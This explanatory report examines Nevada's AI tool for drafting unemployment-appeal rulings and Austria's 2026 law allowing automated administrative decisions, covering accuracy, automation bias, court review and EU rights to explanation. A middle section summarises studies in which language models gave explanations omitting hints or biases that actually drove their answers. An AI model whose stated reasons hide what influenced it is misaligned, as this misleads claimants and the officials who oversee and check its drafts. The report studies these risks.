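DETR first discussed the idea with Google on a sales call in 2023. In June 2024 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that officials hoped to have the tool working that summer. The state approved a contract in August 2024, which Gizmodo put at $1 million. In March 2026 DETR was still a few weeks from launch, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. By then the total price was $2.6 million, and the department had spent about $1.1 million of it.

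Poor accuracy caused the delay. DETR tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought". DETR dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices because it did not deliver the promised benefits.

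This history is hard to reconcile with DETR's earlier statements. In May 2025, Route Fifty described the tool as in use and reported the state's estimate that it made the process four times faster. DETR also entered the project for a 2025 award from the association of state chief information officers. The entry, *Transforming Public Service*, claims that decision times had fallen by up to 75% but gives no supporting data. It also cites the Department of Justice as proof that appeals were meeting federal time limits, although the Department of Labor sets those limits. Officials may have been describing a trial. Neither claimed speedup can have come from the general rollout, which happened later.

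*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the tool was in use by September 2026. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed the cases in which it failed or automation bias may have occurred. Another senator, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who were refused benefits and could not speak to a person during their appeal. It is unclear whether the drafting tool contributed to this, since a referee is still supposed to hold a hearing.

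A legislative committee agreed in August to sponsor a bill on transparency and bias in government AI for the session that starts in February 2027. One Republican member worried that the bill might conflict with President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI. Neal replied that an executive order does not necessarily bind a state. Neal's earlier bill on AI had failed in committee in 2025.

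DETR's most specific safeguards concern data. The information must stay in the continental United States, the state controls the encryption keys, and Google may not use confidential records for other purposes. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and the security documents and thought the platform was secure, but was more worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much. Claimants do not have to consent to the use of AI on their appeal.

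### What the 90% threshold measures

The contract required a 90% success rate. According to The Nevada Independent, this meant that state workers judged the model's decision correct nine times out of ten. The state wanted the actual rate to be slightly higher.

As described, the threshold concerns outcomes, not reasons. If the original referee had believed the supervisor and refused Ms Ortega for that reason, a draft that refused her because she "admitted" not phoning could count as a success, even though she had admitted nothing. The testers may have marked the reasons too, but the reported definition does not require it.

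A 90% score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If referees upheld DETR's original decision in 75% of the old appeals, a program that always wrote "upheld" would score 75%. Two experienced referees would disagree on some cases, and their rate of agreement would show how good 90% is. If the database included the old appeals that DETR used for testing, the model could also have retrieved the original rulings and copied the results.

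Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant who wrote the Nevada Independent opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster*, says research on similar models suggests error rates much higher than 10%. Gizmodo cites one such study, in which researchers from Yale and Stanford found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools used models that are now more than two years old, and answering a research question is a different task from deciding an appeal on a transcript. The study is therefore no reason to assume that Nevada's tool is as bad in 2026, but DETR has not shown how much better it is.

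### How much time is left for checking

DETR said in 2024 that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, and that the model could do it in five minutes. At those speeds, a referee could spend almost three hours checking the model's draft and take no longer than before. The department's estimates of how long referees need for a check are much lower. Its technology chief, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty in 2025 that a check takes three to five minutes, and a spokesperson said in March 2026 that it takes 10 to 30 minutes.

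The time saved depends on the type of case. Stanfield said a very simple ruling could take a referee as little as 15 minutes to write.

| Length of review | Average case (3 hours without the tool) | Very simple case (15 minutes without the tool) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | saves 170 minutes | saves 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | saves 165 minutes | saves nothing |
| 30 minutes | saves 145 minutes | costs an extra 20 minutes |
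| 60 minutes | saves 115 minutes | costs an extra 50 minutes |

*The table allows five minutes for the model to write the draft.*

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings can only come from a very cursory review. Shah is right about simple cases, but DETR's own figures suggest otherwise for the average case, because referees could spend an hour on each draft and still finish in about a third of the time. The claim that the process became four times faster also implies 45 minutes a case, including 40 minutes of checking. The five-minute figure reflects a choice about how to use the time saved, which the technology does not require.

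Even half an hour is too short to reread the transcripts of most hearings. If people speak at 150 words a minute and a referee reads at 240, the transcript of a one-hour hearing takes about 38 minutes to read. Hearings can last five hours, according to Stanfield, and a transcript of that length would take more than three hours to read. Stanfield's answer is that referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for". This answer is good if the draft arrives the same afternoon, but weaker if it arrives three weeks and several dozen hearings later, which is possible because referees have 30 days to rule.

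DETR has not said how many drafts the tool writes. Assume 40 a day on 250 working days a year, with exactly 10% wrong. Referees would then have four drafts to correct each day and 1,000 each year. The share of signed rulings that are wrong would be

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of those that referees correct, and s is the share of sound drafts that they spoil by changing the result. If referees spoil none and correct 95% of the bad drafts, 50 wrong rulings go out in a year. If they correct half, 500 do.

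Referees also made mistakes before the tool existed. If they got 3% of cases wrong (another assumption), they would now have to correct at least 70% of the wrong drafts to be as accurate as before. DETR could measure both rates by having other referees decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the draft. It told Gizmodo that once the tool was running, a committee would meet every three months to monitor it for invented material and bias. On the same assumptions, about 250 wrong drafts would reach referees between meetings.

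### How well people check machine output

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias: following a machine's wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A referee makes the first mistake when she signs a draft ruling based on the wrong statute, and the second when she forgets a witness whom the draft does not mention. DETR describes the review as checking the draft's own citations, which guards mainly against the first mistake.

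The experiment most like Nevada's procedure comes from medicine. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising doctors to answer simulated messages from patients. The doctors could start from AI drafts, some of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The doctors knew medicine as referees know the law, but unlike referees, who hear the witnesses, they had not met the patients.

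Experience only partly protects people from bad AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% and 20% correctly. DETR's award entry recommends the tool as an aid for training new staff, and Stanfield also called it "somewhat of a training tool". But new referees are the most likely to accept a bad draft, and they may not learn to write a ruling without the tool.

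The evidence from government is less one-sided than Driscoll suggests in calling automation bias one of the best-documented findings in the field. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. They also saw a brief prediction rather than several pages of persuasive reasons. The result shows only that participants trusted the two sources about equally in these experiments, not that people check advice well.

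Improving the model may make the referees worse at checking. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A referee who reads ten drafts a day will get about one bad draft a day if the model is 90% accurate, but only one a week if it is 98% accurate. Fewer wrong rulings would probably still go out overall, but a referee who has signed 49 good drafts in a row is likely to read the fiftieth less closely. State senator Skip Daly made the same point: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

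Courts have had the same trouble with drafts. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to write orders. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and named people who had nothing to do with the case. The judges issued them despite having good reason to be careful.

### Why the reasons may not explain the recommendation

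A model writes both the recommendation and the reasons word by word. Something in the file, such as the claimant's broken English or a run of past appeals that employers won, can push it towards refusing a claim. It can then produce a paragraph about missed phone calls because rulings on dismissed workers usually contain one. The paragraph may be a sound argument and still not describe what led the model to recommend refusal.

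Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and defended that choice with arguments about the subject. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that this pattern had changed, and only one mentioned the pattern.

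Newer models write out their working before they answer, but that working can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested two such models by adding a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The working that left out the hint was longer, on average, than the working that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more truthful.

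Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself 13% of the time, giving a plausible argument for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 0.04% of the time when it reasoned at length. The evaluator METR found that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working it through in writing, the working almost always showed that the model had used it. So written working seems to be a fair guide to the hard steps in an argument but a poor one to small nudges.

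Both findings are about the model's working, whereas a referee receives a finished ruling. She should worry about small nudges, because a name or a dialect can act as one. DETR could test for them by changing only the name in a closed case, running it again several times and checking whether the recommendation changes more often than it does by chance. A referee could not detect the effect by reading the draft, since the reasons would be about the phone calls whether or not the name had influenced the recommendation.

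### When a referee signs reasons that were not hers

Suppose the model recommended refusing Ms Ortega for a bad reason that the draft leaves out, and the reason given in the draft is that the supervisor's account was more consistent. The referee heard both witnesses and had already reached that view. When the referee signs, the reason in the draft is her own, and how the model reached its recommendation doesn't matter. Judges often adopt arguments from lawyers paid to make them, and nobody thinks the ruling depends on what the lawyer privately believed.

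Suppose the referee disbelieved Ms Ortega because of something Ms Ortega said about an earlier job. The draft does not mention it, but it reaches the result the referee wanted, so the referee signs. The letter then leaves out the referee's reason for disbelieving her. Even a perfect explanation of how the model works would not supply that reason, because it came from the referee.

The two problems occur together if the referee has no view of her own and signs because the software recommended a refusal. Her real reason is then the recommendation, and whatever influenced the model has decided the case. The *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact reasons does not protect against this, because she adopts the draft's reasons before the ruling goes out. The signed letter would also look the same as one from a referee who had reached that view herself.

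In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri object to a more extreme, imagined version of this arrangement, in which a program scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims, and a chatbot then writes a justification for the score. In their view, this text doesn't sufficiently explain the decision, because the decision was made on other grounds. Nevada's model doesn't produce a separate score, but a referee who simply accepts its recommendation is in a similar position.

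### Can a referee delegate the thinking?

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that in many cases the state owes people a decision reasoned by a human, as well as an explanation of it. He allows exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence or a driver filmed running a red light, but not for contested benefits. On this view, a referee must do more than check every fact in the draft, because a ruling should reflect engagement with the case, including an understanding of how a refusal will affect the person.

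Defenders of drafting tools compare them to law clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a model only predicts the next token. This is his weakest point, because how the software produces text doesn't determine whether the resulting argument is right, and a referee can test the argument on its merits.

Human feeling does not always improve a decision, either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Those researchers had varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Tests on many other models produced largely the same result.

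Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes the model a better or worse judge, since experienced judges may depart from a rule for good reasons. The experiment also used an agreed statement of facts. In Ms Ortega's appeal the facts are disputed, and following precedent does not show who is lying about a phone call.

Pasquale's stronger argument is that the law sometimes gives a task to a particular person. His main authority is *Tickner*, the Australian case on the minister who had not read the women's evidence. American courts require an explanation more than proof of thought, so Pasquale has to rely on the word "articulate" in *State Farm* to find a duty to think. *Morgan v. United States* (1936), an older American case about the fees charged by livestock dealers, would support him better. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". It allowed subordinates to sift and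 analyse the evidence, but required the official who made the decision to consider it.

Adam Samaha, another law professor, is more tolerant of officials who approve work they have not examined. In an article on rubber stamps that Pasquale quotes, he argues that approving without much thought can be a way to get decent decisions at a bearable cost, or to cope with too much work. This is plausible where the person who prepares the decision knows more than the person who signs it, as when a minister signs a specialist's technical order. In Nevada the referee knows more, having questioned the witnesses when the model did not, so rubber-stamping the model's draft would discard the best information anyone has about the case.

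Samaha also doubts that audits could easily catch rubber-stamping, which is hard to define or prove. Even random audits cost money, and the courts that might want them often have no power to set them up. These problems are smaller when software writes the drafts than when people do, because the system can record every draft and every change. DETR could at least use those records to find referees who sign everything within two minutes. It could also insert a few drafts with known errors, as the researchers did with the doctors, and count how many the referees correct.

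The officials' best argument is that slow appeals hurt people too. During the pandemic, the delays left Nevadans unable to pay for housing, cars and basic necessities. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the federal Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the tool could be worthwhile if it gets claimants paid sooner and referees have time to check its drafts properly. She also said that agencies should use such tools only after showing that they are at least as good as a person. DETR has not published evidence that its tool meets that standard.

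Delay is also a less urgent reason to use the tool than it was. Sewell told Gizmodo that the backlog was more than 40,000 appeals when he took over in 2023. By September 2024, before the tool was in use, it was below 5,000, so DETR had cleared most of it by other means. Faster rulings would still help people now waiting, but the state could use some of the saved time to check the drafts.

Pasquale and Malgieri also take delay seriously. They cite figures for federal disability benefits showing that 36% of about a million applicants succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they should have had sooner. They suggest letting software speed up the most obviously deserving claims without requiring written reasons, and keeping human reasoning for the rest. This fits disability benefits better than Nevada's unemployment appeals, where a former employer may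 be on the other side. A decision to pay Ms Ortega can raise the hotel's unemployment taxes, so the hotel also has a claim to reasons.

### What a court could still correct

A claimant who loses before a Nevada referee can ask a Board of Review to look at the case and then go to a district court. Under the state's unemployment statute, the court may decide only questions of law. It must accept the Board's factual findings if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court therefore cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. She was concerned that a fact the software invented could survive an appeal.

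That concern is overstated when no evidence at all supports a stated fact, but it is well founded for subtler mistakes.

| Mistake in Ms Ortega's ruling | Could the court correct it? |
|---|---|
| The draft applies the wrong statute. | Yes. This is a question of law. |
| It says she admitted that she never phoned, and nothing in the transcript supports this. | Usually, if the finding mattered to the result and her lawyer checks the transcript. |
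| It prefers the supervisor's account, and the referee signed without weighing the two. | Very rarely. The supervisor's testimony is evidence, so it supports the finding. |
| It leaves out a colleague who heard her phone. | Sometimes, if the omission is serious enough to make the ruling unreasonable. |

It makes sense for a court to defer to a referee who watched the witnesses and decided whom to believe. If the model decided whom to believe from a transcript, the court has the same transcript and no reason to think the model judged it better. The court will still defer, because the signed ruling presents the decision as the referee's.

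American courts have considered findings that a judge did not write. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings in a sex discrimination case. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that the findings are still the judge's and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The losing side had a chance to respond to the draft before the judge adopted it, whereas Nevada's published procedure does not give Ms Ortega that chance.

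This tolerance has a limit. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a prisoner sentenced to death objected that a Georgia judge had signed an order drafted entirely by the state's lawyers, without his lawyers' knowledge. The order described statements by someone who had never testified. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the order's findings deserved deference. A Nevada claimant would have a similar argument if a ruling quoted a nonexistent witness.

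Driscoll relies instead on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), under which courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest to decide how much procedure a person is owed. But in that case the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, and Nevada does hold hearings. A claimant would have to show that the drafting tool makes errors more likely and that a particular safeguard would reduce them, which would require knowing how many bad drafts referees sign.

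Ms Ortega could not easily find out what happened in her own case. In the *Morgan* litigation, lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record. The Supreme Court said in 1941 that this should never have happened, because judges do not probe an official's mental processes. Later cases allow an exception for strong evidence of bad faith. Ms Ortega might argue that a log showing the draft was open for 90 seconds records conduct, not thought. But she would first have to learn that a model wrote the draft and that DETR had kept the log.

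## Austria's bill for decisions issued without a human check

In autumn 2026 Austria's parliament passed a bill that lets authorities issue some decisions without an official reading them first. The bill amends the General Administrative Procedure Act, the default code for Austrian authorities in matters from business licences to subsidies. The Act had required an official to approve every written decision, even those a computer produced in bulk, although tax law and a few other fields had exceptions.

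The lower house passed the bill on 23 September and the upper house approved it on 8 October, over the opposition's objections, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a parliamentary press report. The bill takes effect at the end of the day the government publishes it in the Federal Law Gazette. Even then, an authority cannot automate anything until a regulation or a specific law names the type of case and the authority announces its plans online. It can automate only proceedings that begin after the announcement.

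### What authorities may automate

The main provision of Österreichisches Parlament's *Regierungsvorlage*, the bill that the government introduced in June 2026, is the new section 18a. Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes, define a decision as fully automated if a system generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. It still counts as fully automated if an official typed in the data or checks a random sample later. If an official thoroughly examines the system's draft and then confirms it, the ordinary rule on human approval applies.

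That leaves open whether an official who confirms a draft after a glance has approved it. Unless a regulation covers the type of case, a decision that no human has approved has no legal effect, so a decision's validity could depend on what counts as approval. A court would probably accept the official's signature as approval.

For fully automated decisions, section 18a sets four minimum conditions:

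- The system must be sufficiently traceable in technical terms.
- A competent authority must have tested it and documented the tests.
- The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
- It must keep checking that the decisions are lawful.

Each decision must carry the authority's electronic signature and a notice that it is fully automated. The explanatory notes also describe a compulsory plain-language summary with each decision. The bill contains no such requirement, so the passage may be left over from an earlier draft.

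Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the lower house that the aim was to support officials, not to replace them, and gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce, WKÖ (2026), also supports automation for simple, standardised procedures. The case for automation is good where an official has nothing to judge, because approving thousands of identical fee notices by hand protects nobody. A related part of the bill lets authorities grant some benefits without an application if they can find all the relevant facts in official registers, which would help people who never apply. But the government's impact assessment, Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026), gives no estimate of the savings because the drafters found they could not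 make a valid one.

### Chatbots that take applications

Vienna and Linz already have chatbots that answer questions. Under sections 13 and 13a of the amended Act, a chatbot can also turn a conversation into a formal application and give the procedural guidance that officials owe people without a lawyer. The Austrian bar association, Österreichischer Rechtsanwaltskammertag, calls this a paradigm shift because authorities have not previously had to coach people on the substance of a successful application.

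Suppose Ms Leitner applies for a heating grant through her town's chatbot. She tells it that her daughter lives with her from Monday to Friday, but it writes an application for a household of one adult, leaving out the daughter. The bill's drafters envisage some chatbots that ask the applicant to confirm the text and others that file it directly. An authority that wanted to avoid this mistake would choose a chatbot that asks for confirmation.

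The authority must store the whole conversation and promptly give Ms Leitner access to it and to the application. Elisabeth Kittl, a Green member of the upper house, objected that everything people tell the chatbot would end up in official files. That is a real loss of privacy, but the record would let Ms Leitner show what she said. British asylum seekers, by contrast, do not see the summaries of their interviews.

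### Who chooses the types of case

Under Section 18a, the highest authority responsible for a subject chooses by regulation which decisions may be automated, and a lower authority can add others that the regulation does not cover. The type of case must be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the technology. The section excludes decisions in appeals and similar remedies, and has stricter rules for cases that depend on sensitive data, such as health records.

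Pröll assured the committee examining the bill that only mass decisions, such as those on similar subsidy applications, would qualify, not individual building permits. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). Neither assurance is in the bill. According to the notes, typical mass procedures that leave little to interpret are clearly suitable, but discretionary decisions are not ruled out if the authority can decide in advance how it will use its discretion.

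The digital rights organisation epicenter.works asked parliament for firmer limits in an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). In a later article, it points out that the highest authority can be a minister, a state government or any of about 2,092 municipal councils, and that nothing in the bill excludes asylum or social assistance. Michael Schilchegger of the opposition Freedom Party also wanted the law to name the suitable fields, and said he could imagine a unanimous vote if the government compromised.

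This objection is persuasive. A small town may have nobody who can judge a supplier's test results, and it would save money by judging them generously. The drafters expect regulations from the highest authority to be better in most cases, for consistency, but the bill does not require that authority to issue them.

### Two weeks to object, two months to revoke

Ms Leitner can cancel an automated refusal by objecting in writing within two weeks, without giving a reason. The decision lapses even if it was correct, and an official must then decide the case. If the official also refuses her, she can go to an administrative court. This is a stronger remedy than anyone had in the earlier cases, where people had to find a fault and argue about it.

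However, someone who receives €300 but believes €400 is due loses the €300 by objecting, at least until the official decides. An authority that skips the required tests acts unlawfully, but its decision still becomes final if nobody objects in time, and the recipient is unlikely to know about the tests.

Because the objection removes the automated decision, courts will normally see only the official's replacement decision. Judges will therefore have few chances to rule on whether a machine's reasons were adequate. Reasons also matter earlier, because Ms Leitner will object only if something in the letter makes her doubt it, and a vague or persuasive explanation could lead her to miss the remedy.

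After the time for objecting has passed, the authority can still revoke or alter the decision until two months after issue, without having to prove an error. If Ms Leitner had received a grant on 1 March, she could object until 15 March, and the town could take the grant back until 1 May. The drafters compare this power to an emergency brake for a fault that may have affected many cases. They argue that an authority could not investigate every decision in time. The bill requires the authority to interfere with people's acquired rights as little as possible. Opposition members objected that people could not rely on the decisions they received. This concern would be reasonable for a recipient who had already spent the money.

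### What "decisive influence" means

Austria's Constitutional Court approved computer-generated decisions in 1987. It held that the constitution does not require a signature, a named official or even that a person made the decision in their own mind. But the authority named on the decision must have caused it to be issued and must be able to decisively influence the automated process. Otherwise, someone else could in effect govern in the authority's name.

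epicenter.works describes this as a requirement that a human official keep decisive influence. As the explanatory notes set out the case law, the influence has to belong to the authority, and its officials can exercise it in advance. In a 1980 ruling the court had accepted two ways of tracing a computer's decision to the authority. An official could approve the printout, or the authority could approve the program, provided that the program left the people operating it no choices of their own.

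The second way suits a program that follows fixed rules. If the head of a town's grants office approves the income limits and the formula, she has settled every result in advance. Approving a language model does not settle the results, because she cannot work out from the program what it will do with a particular file. The drafters accept that systems built on machine learning do not automatically meet the requirement, and that factors outside the law may influence their results unnoticed. They propose more testing, continued checks and enough information for the authority to make an informed forecast of the results.

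epicenter.works objects that these are ordinary precautions for any government software, and that they sidestep the question of influence. That is partly right. A test may show that a model agrees with experienced officials in 98 cases out of 100, but not that a particular refusal follows from anything the authority decided. An authority cannot foresee everything its human caseworkers will do either, though, and nobody doubts that their decisions belong to it. The difference is that a caseworker can be asked for her grounds and is responsible for them.

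According to the notes, an authority using machine learning must be able to trace the training data and must test and approve the system again after each adaptation. If courts enforced these remarks literally, authorities could not use most commercial chatbots, because the developers of the leading language models do not publish all their training data and often replace models. But the bill itself requires only "sufficient" traceability, and the drafters say that machine learning must be able to meet that standard because its use would otherwise be practically impossible.

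### Language models are neither named nor excluded

The bill refers to automated decisions and automated dialogue systems but does not mention artificial intelligence or language models. In the notes, the drafters discuss AI that learns from data, which includes language models, but do not name them. An authority could therefore use a language model under section 18a if it met the conditions, but nothing in the bill encourages this.

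Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat who supported the bill, told the lower house that it was meant to automate the handling of existing data and information, not to have AI work out the facts of a case. Veit Dengler, an independent member, thought the risks were too high unless the law treated machine learning and generative AI differently. According to Grüne (2026), the committee got no answer when it asked which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run and who would control them.

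Critics could point to recent errors by Austria's state-run assistant, "ida", which had described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a minister, epicenter.works reports. Dengler's proposed distinction would barely have restricted the government if it only wanted to automate fee notices.

### Programs whose steps can be printed

Suppose the town's rules allow a heating grant to a single adult with an income of up to €1,600 a month, plus €300 for each child at home. A rule-based program that received Ms Leitner's application could print its steps:

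1. Household, from the application: one adult, no children.
2. Income limit: €1,600.
3. Income, from the payslips: €1,850.
4. Difference: €250 above the limit.
5. Result: refused.

These steps are both the explanation and the way the program reached the result. The refusal is wrong, because the limit would be €1,900 with her daughter included, but Ms Leitner can see the mistake in the first line.

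Such programs can still do great harm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used simple arithmetic to average people's annual income, and unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Printing the steps does not make a rule lawful, but it lets a lawyer identify exactly what to challenge.

If a language model decided the grant, it could write equally tidy steps, but these would also be generated text, which can leave out what influenced the answer, as the experiments discussed in the Nevada case showed. A rule-based program always gives the same result for the same input. An operator can make a language model much more consistent by having it always choose the most probable next word, but this does not reveal why that word was the most probable.

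A hybrid system combines the two. The rules decide, and a language model turns the steps into a readable letter. The authority can then approve the rules in advance, which fits the 1980 ruling, and Ms Leitner gets an explanation in ordinary language or in her mother tongue. The danger is the same as in any rewrite. A model might produce this sentence:

> Your income of €1,850 a month is above the limit for your household, so we cannot pay you the grant.

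The sentence accurately describes the program's steps and is clearer than the steps themselves. But it leaves out the line about children, so she has no reason to suspect that the town has counted her household wrongly. The authority could prevent this by printing the facts and figures directly from the program and letting the model write only the sentences that connect them.

The model also should not answer points that the rules do not cover. If Ms Leitner wrote that her boiler had broken, the program would not have taken it into account, so a letter saying that the town had done so would give her an invented reason.

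Some systems combine the two in the opposite order. A language model extracts the facts from the documents, and the rules do the arithmetic. This is much riskier than it looks, because in many cases the result depends entirely on the facts.

| Arrangement | What settles the result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rules decide and print their steps | Approved rules and the data entered | A wrong rule or fact, which the reader can see |
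| Rules decide, a model writes the letter | Approved rules and the data entered | The letter changes or omits a step |
| A model extracts the facts, rules decide | Largely the model's reading of the file | A false fact, followed by correct arithmetic |
| A model decides and writes the reasons | The model | Reasons that do not reflect what produced the result |

### Can a language model's text count as reasons?

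The bill leaves Austria's duty to give reasons unchanged. Under section 58 of the Act, a decision must include reasons if it does not give the person everything they asked for. Section 60 requires the authority to set out its findings, the considerations that were decisive in weighing the evidence, and its view of the law. A rule-based program can meet this requirement when there is no evidence to weigh. If a language model resolves a conflict in the evidence, the authority must still state the decisive considerations, but its only source for them is the model's own account.

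Legal scholars disagree about whether that should be a problem. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, in the comparative book chapter *What's in the Box?* (2021), argue that the law should hold machines to the same standard of explanation as people. Courts ask whether a caseworker's reasons connect the facts to the law well enough for the person affected to understand and contest the result, and have never asked how the caseworker's brain produced the decision. On this view, if a machine's text meets that test, it would be a double standard to also require the state to explain the machine's inner workings.

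Pasquale's argument, discussed in the Nevada case, leads to the opposite conclusion for contested benefits. On this view, better text would not be enough, because the state owes people a decision that a human has reasoned through. The Court of Justice of the European Union raised a different concern in a 2022 case about screening airline passengers. It warned that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The legislation in that case required criteria fixed in advance, so the ruling is not a general ban on AI in official decisions.

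The two sides partly disagree about what reasons are. On one view, they are a justification that a court can test, so a good one is useful whoever wrote it. On the other, they are the grounds on which the authority acted. A language model that decides alone cannot be relied on to supply those grounds, and nobody else can supply them, because no official had any. The wording of section 60 supports the second view, since it refers to considerations that were decisive, not ones that would have been sufficient. German law is similar. Holding language models to the same standard as human officials does not obviously support automated decisions either, because courts reject an official's after-the-fact reasons when they replace the real ones, as *Ermakov* shows.

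The argument about double standards is stronger for a hybrid, because the authority has grounds, namely the rules it approved, and the model only puts them into words. An official who asks a colleague to word a letter does much the same.

Olsen and colleagues also propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. Officials would review draft decisions without knowing whether a person or a program had written them, so they could not trust or distrust a draft merely because a machine wrote it.

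But the chapter appeared before chatbots became widely available, and convincing official prose is now easy to generate. A model could pass by imitating the office's usual letters, including their bad habits, while giving reasons that had nothing to do with its results. The test would be more informative if a person and the program decided the same cases separately and a third official compared their findings, results and reasons with the file. That would measure the quality of the decisions, but not whether the model's explanations accurately described how it reached them.

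### What EU law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The Austrian drafters designed the two-week objection partly to meet this condition, since it guarantees a decision by a human. They discuss Article 22 at length, which is hard to reconcile with the impact assessment's statement that the bill falls outside the scope of EU law.

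A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. An official who always accepts a model's proposed outcome might be in a similar position to the lender. The court has not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to drafts of public decisions.

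In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

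The right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people request information about how their data is used, so it is separate from the duty to give reasons in a decision letter. It applies to public authorities as well as companies. The words "actually applied" also make it hard to defend a model-written explanation that is merely plausible.

A rule-based program can easily show how different data would affect its decision. It could tell Ms Leitner that she would have qualified with €250 less income, or with one child at home. An authority using a language model could rerun the case with one fact changed, much as Nevada could test its tool for the influence of a name. Rerunning the case would give better evidence than asking the model to explain itself, although it tests only the facts that someone thought to change.

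The authority cannot refuse to explain just because a supplier claims that its system is a trade secret. The court held that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even if a human made the final decision. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, because the Act does not treat them as AI.

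Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on the listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the date of Article 86 unchanged, but it would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, and without them a right to an explanation of such a system has little practical value.

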